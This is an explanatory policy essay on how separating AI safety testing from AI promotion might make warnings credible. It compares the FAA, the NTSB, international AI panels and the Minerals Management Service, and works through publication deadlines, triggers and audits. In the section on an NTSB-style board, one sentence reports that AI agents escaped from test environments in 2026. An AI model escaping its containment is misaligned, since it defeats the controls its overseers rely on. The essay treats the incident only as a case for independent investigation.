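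None of this reduced the FAA's reliance on manufacturers. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that Congress encouraged this arrangement. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and the FAA's specialists did not fully understand how powerful it was. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aviation journalist Meg Godlewski reports that a Senate committee later concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that its staff had worked under "undue pressure".

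The FAA also failed to tell the public that, after the first crash, its analysts had estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots how to handle the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Two days after the second crash, when China and many other countries had already grounded the plane, the FAA said it saw no basis for doing the same. It grounded the plane the next day. The public learned of the estimate nine months later, from a committee of the House of Representatives.

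By 2018 the FAA had been without its mandate to promote aviation for 22 years. But it had approved the 737 MAX, so warning about the plane also meant admitting its own mistake. A body that both certified AI systems and warned about them would have the same problem.

The FAA's wider record is much better than this case suggests. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a scheduled American passenger airline killed more than one person. But flying had been getting safer long before 1996, so this record is weak evidence that changing the mandate helped. In December 2020 Congress ordered major changes to how the FAA delegates its work, which addressed the cause of the failure more directly than the 1996 law had.

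### Regulators that answer to the legislature

Lawmakers who want more distance usually give a regulator a board with members from different parties, fixed terms, and protection from dismissal without good cause. Some also give it its own income, often from fees that the regulated companies pay. Carrigan and Poole write that many scholars consider this income the most important protection, because politicians who can't dismiss board members can still cut a regulator's budget. Critics worry that a regulator will be lenient with companies that fund it, but Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence of this.

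A board doesn't stop a government from changing what a regulator does. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which sues American employers for discrimination, has had a board since it was founded. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a general counsel sympathetic to business, and the number of lawsuits fell almost immediately. It rose just as abruptly after the counsel left. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a board whose members serve fixed terms, but a president still dismissed one of them.

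A legal right to publish, like that of Britain's Food Standards Agency, is probably harder to take away quietly. Few people may notice if a minister appoints a chair who is more reluctant to publish, but only Parliament can repeal a section of an act, and its members would want to know why.

### An investigator with nothing to defend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents. It began in 1967 inside the new transport department, and Congress made it fully independent from 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. Congress funds the board, which publishes its findings and recommendations without needing anyone's permission.

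The NTSB doesn't certify aircraft, so it can call a design dangerous without admitting an error of its own. In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines plane, it urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in sealed holds. The FAA decided in 1993 that the benefits did not justify the cost. The 1996 ValuJet fire started in a hold of this type. The NTSB named the FAA's refusal among the causes of the crash, and the FAA required the equipment in 1998.

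The NTSB warned of the danger eight years early, and the FAA did not act on the warning. The NTSB can't order anyone to act, but the transport department must answer its recommendations within 90 days, which at least puts a refusal and the reasons for it on record. The public could then see that the FAA had weighed the danger against the cost, and later judge how well it had done so.

An AI board on this model would be well suited to investigating incidents like those in 2026, when agents escaped from test environments. Britain's institute investigated its own accident and published the result, but readers had to trust it to judge itself strictly. An outside investigator would remove that doubt. The board would be less useful for a danger that has never caused an accident, such as AI that improves itself without human control.

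The NTSB's independence also has limits. Its investigators rely on manufacturers' engineers, who take part in inquiries as formal parties because they know the machines best. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

### International panels

Scientists from many countries can write a report that no single minister controls. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit, is the best-known example in AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about 100 experts who review what researchers know about advanced AI. About 30 governments and several international organisations nominate advisers, but the writers decide what goes in the report. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and another in February 2026.

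The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI, which its General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The panel's yearly report is supposed to inform policy but not make policy recommendations.

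These panels help most by making findings more credible. Officials in Pakistan, for example, might dismiss an American report on a Chinese model but accept the same finding from scientists whom 117 countries had approved. But governments can withhold their support. The United States and Paraguay voted against the UN panel's members, and the United States did not back the second edition of Bengio's report after supporting the first.

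The panels uncover less new information because they review existing research and don't test models themselves. Their reports mostly leave out what companies and national testers keep secret. An annual review is also slow for a field like AI, and Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025 because so much had changed.

Their funding also limits their independence. Britain pays for Bengio's report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff who coordinate it, so the report and the institute are not fully independent sources. The UN panel depends on the UN's strained budget and on voluntary contributions, which a displeased government can withhold.

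### What separation can cost

One argument for separation comes from *Too Many Things to Do*, in which Biber (2009) argues that an agency with several goals will neglect one that is hard to measure and gets in the way of one that is easy to measure. The US Forest Service, for example, can count the timber it sells much more easily than the damage to a forest's wildlife. Similarly, Canada can measure progress toward its AI adoption target more easily than how well it warns people about AI risks. A separate body can make warning its main task and hire people who care about it.

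Performance scores give this argument some support. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme on how far it achieved its goals. Carrigan's (2012) dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, used these ratings to compare 144 agencies.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
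| Regulates and has other tasks | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower than the others after Carrigan allowed for their budgets and political leanings. They scored about equally badly on their regulatory work and their other work (49.0 and 48.2). Their staff were somewhat less likely to feel sure how their jobs related to the agency's goals, though this explained only part of the gap.

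These figures can't settle the question for AI. The other tasks included collecting taxes and managing land, which don't always conflict with regulation the way promotion does. Only 11 agencies had no task besides regulation. The scores also measured whether programmes met their goals, so an agency that concealed dangers could have scored well.

Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, according to Newsday (2026). Many critics put much of the blame on the agency's double role, concluding that an agency that earned money from drilling had been unwilling to restrain it.

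Carrigan found this explanation weak. The staff who collected revenue and those who oversaw drilling had different managers and little to do with each other. Before the spill, reformers had wanted them to cooperate more, because poor coordination was costing the government money. The fees that supported the agency's budget gave it a small reason to be strict, since they came from leases that were not yet producing oil. Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, which could have led the agency to neglect one goal in favor of the other. But Carrigan attributes the agency's preference for drilling mainly to politicians and a public who wanted more domestic oil.

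If that is right, a new safety agency would have faced the same pressure. Other evidence reflects worse on the old agency. In *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010), The Denver Post reported that the agency had suppressed its own scientists' warnings about drilling in the Arctic. It had also required no changes after a consultant warned that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water. Political pressure may well have caused both failures, but scientists with a right to publish could have made the warnings known anyway.

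The double role would have hurt the agency's credibility even if it had done no other harm. Once the oil was flowing, people had an obvious reason to disbelieve whatever the agency said about safety. Carrigan and Poole point out that conflicting goals can damage a regulator's standing even if they didn't cause the failure.

The Interior Department divided its offshore energy agency in 2011, giving leasing to one bureau, safety to another and revenue to a third office. The two bureaus still answered to the same secretary. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the two bureaus again, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. Secretaries made both changes by order, without a vote in Congress.

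The merger had respectable reasons behind it. The offshore industry's trade association complained that two overlapping agencies produced inconsistencies and delays. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, said people had discussed reuniting the agencies ever since the split to make government more efficient, not because oil companies were pressing for it (Holland & Knight, 2026). Juliette Kayyem, who directed the national response to the spill, disagreed in E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, warning that in a joint agency the push for licences "starts to overwhelm". Democrats in Congress have asked its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate, according to Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

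The government had created the joint agency to improve efficiency. Before 1982, two agencies shared the work, and their failure to coordinate cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost revenue. Separating AI testers from the officials who buy and use AI could also weaken coordination. The testers would hear less about tools that fail in ordinary use, and companies might tell them less. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve in 2010, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, argued that the Federal Reserve gained knowledge from each of its roles that it needed for the other. Congress let it keep supervision but moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

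Biber adds that somebody still has to choose between the goals after a split. If one agency promotes AI and another warns about it, a minister or cabinet committee must decide between them when they disagree, and may favour the measurable goal just as the old agency did. Giving the warning body a veto risks long delays instead. In California, several agencies with a single aim each had the power to block the expansion of the port of Oakland, and years of environmental reviews and lawsuits did not settle where to put the dredged mud. Similar vetoes over a hospital's AI tools could keep a good diagnostic system out of use for years.

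A promoter may ignore a warning body that has no veto, but this is not inevitable. The American commission that licenses hydroelectric dams used to care mostly about approving them quickly. In 1986 Congress required it to take advice from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously, and it began to attach more environmental conditions to its licences. But Biber cites evidence that agencies are often reluctant to criticise each other in public, particularly when they expect little benefit and a political quarrel. An AI warning body that had to work with the adoption ministry every week might soon avoid saying anything critical in public.

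### Using AI in order to understand it

Some people who worry about AI risk want governments to adopt AI faster. They argue that officials who never use AI will understand it poorly and fall behind companies whose AI systems help them work faster every month. A regulator whose staff read every document themselves can't supervise a company that produces documents automatically. Slow adoption now may also lead to hasty adoption later, when a crisis forces offices to install systems they haven't had time to test.

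These are good reasons for a warning body to use AI, but it can do so without promoting AI. Its testers could use AI every day and record where it goes wrong without having an adoption target. Other departments could also report failures to the body, which would replace much of the knowledge it might lose through separation.

A testing institute that relied on one company's model for its daily work would be slow to say that the model was unsafe. It could reduce this risk by using several suppliers and publishing its contracts. The work could also overstretch its staff, which is one reason Cavanaugh and Camilleri would keep the British institute out of public-sector adoption.

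### Commitments that need no new body

A government can also bind itself and its existing testers to rules about what they will publish. When a body that promotes AI publishes nothing about a model, people usually learn little, because the model may be safe, the testers may be busy or a minister may have stopped the report. People can infer more from the silence if a rule excludes some of these explanations.

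When publication dates are fixed, officials can't use being busy as an excuse for not publishing. National statistics offices announce months ahead when they will publish figures on jobs and prices, so a missing release would itself be news. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak employment figures on schedule, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner the same day. The fixed date did not prevent this reprisal, but the public saw both it and the figures.

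Automatic release goes further because nobody has to decide to publish. Every completed test result might go on a public website after 30 days unless the institute announced a delay, for instance while a company fixed a flaw. Such rules need enforcement. A 2007 American law requires the organisers of many clinical trials to report results within a year of finishing, but Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only 41% had met the deadline. When most results are late, a patient can infer almost nothing about a drug from a missing one.

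An institute can also state before a test what result would trigger a warning. Suppose it uses the simulated attack on a company network that American and British testers ran in 2026, and promises to warn the public if a model succeeds in at least three of ten attempts. Suppose also that every model is either strong, with a 60% chance of success on each attempt, or weak, with a 10% chance. A bank's head of security thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is strong.

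Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be strong, and about 198 of those would succeed at least three times. Of the 800 weak ones, about 56 would also do so by luck. The institute would therefore issue 254 warnings, 78% of them about strong models. It would stay silent about the other 746, of which only 2 would be strong, so its silence should lower the bank's estimate of the chance that a model is strong from 20% to about 0.3%.

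If a minister quietly blocks half of the warnings, 99 more strong models and 28 more weak ones get no warning from the institute. Of the 873 models that now have no warning, 101 are strong, so the absence of a warning lowers the bank's estimate only to 12%.

A deadline changes this. Suppose the institute must publish every result within 30 days, good or bad, and ordinary problems delay 15 of the 746 good ones past the deadline. The minister still blocks half of the warnings, so 127 bad results are also missing. Of these 142 missing results, 99 concern strong models, so when a result misses the deadline, the bank should conclude that there is a 70% chance the model is strong.

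| Rule | Belief after a warning | Belief after a published good result | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, with no interference | 78% | None published | 0.3% |
| Trigger, but a minister blocks half of the warnings | 78% | None published | 12% |
| Trigger and deadline, with the same interference | 78% | 0.3% | 70% |

Under a deadline, a minister gains very little by blocking a warning, because the missing result alarms people almost as much as the warning would have. When a good result arrives on time, people can believe it, because there is almost no room for a hidden danger of this kind. That credible reassurance gives a government that wants people to adopt AI a strong reason to accept the rule.

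The rule works only if the trigger is sensible and the institute gets the model. A minister might set the trigger so high that no model would ever reach it, so the institute should explain its choice of trigger and remain free to warn about results below it. If a company refuses to provide a model, the institute can't test it, and no deadline applies. The institute could instead count the deadline from the day it requests access, and publish any refusal. Readers in September 2026 would then have seen immediately which American models the British institute had not received.

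Publishing dissent lets readers see disagreements inside an institute. Members of the NTSB can attach their own statements to its reports, and the EU's food safety authority publishes minority opinions. If testers have this right and nobody uses it, readers can infer that no one objected strongly. Without that right, a unanimous report may mean only that the doubters lost the argument in private. Junior staff may still fear that dissenting would hurt their careers, so an institute could publish the number of testers who disagreed and their reasons, but not their names.

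An outside audit checks whether an institute has kept its other promises. Auditors would compare a random sample of its full records with what it published. Suppose the institute ran 100 tests and hid 5 of the results. Auditors who checked 20 tests would have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five, and those who checked 40 would have a 93% chance. A clean audit would make the absence of bad results much more reassuring.

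The auditors also need to be independent. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations article on trust in AI, wants companies to disclose what they pay outside reviewers and on what terms. Nguyen also suggests that companies give the money to a separate non-profit, which would decide which reviewers to fund. The same arrangement could work for a government institute if Parliament or Congress chose and paid its auditors. Nguyen also wants Congress to create a self-regulatory body for AI companies that could certify evaluators and enforce standards, and suggests that the Commerce Department could be responsible for it. Because that department also promotes American AI abroad, the new body would need its own publication rule.
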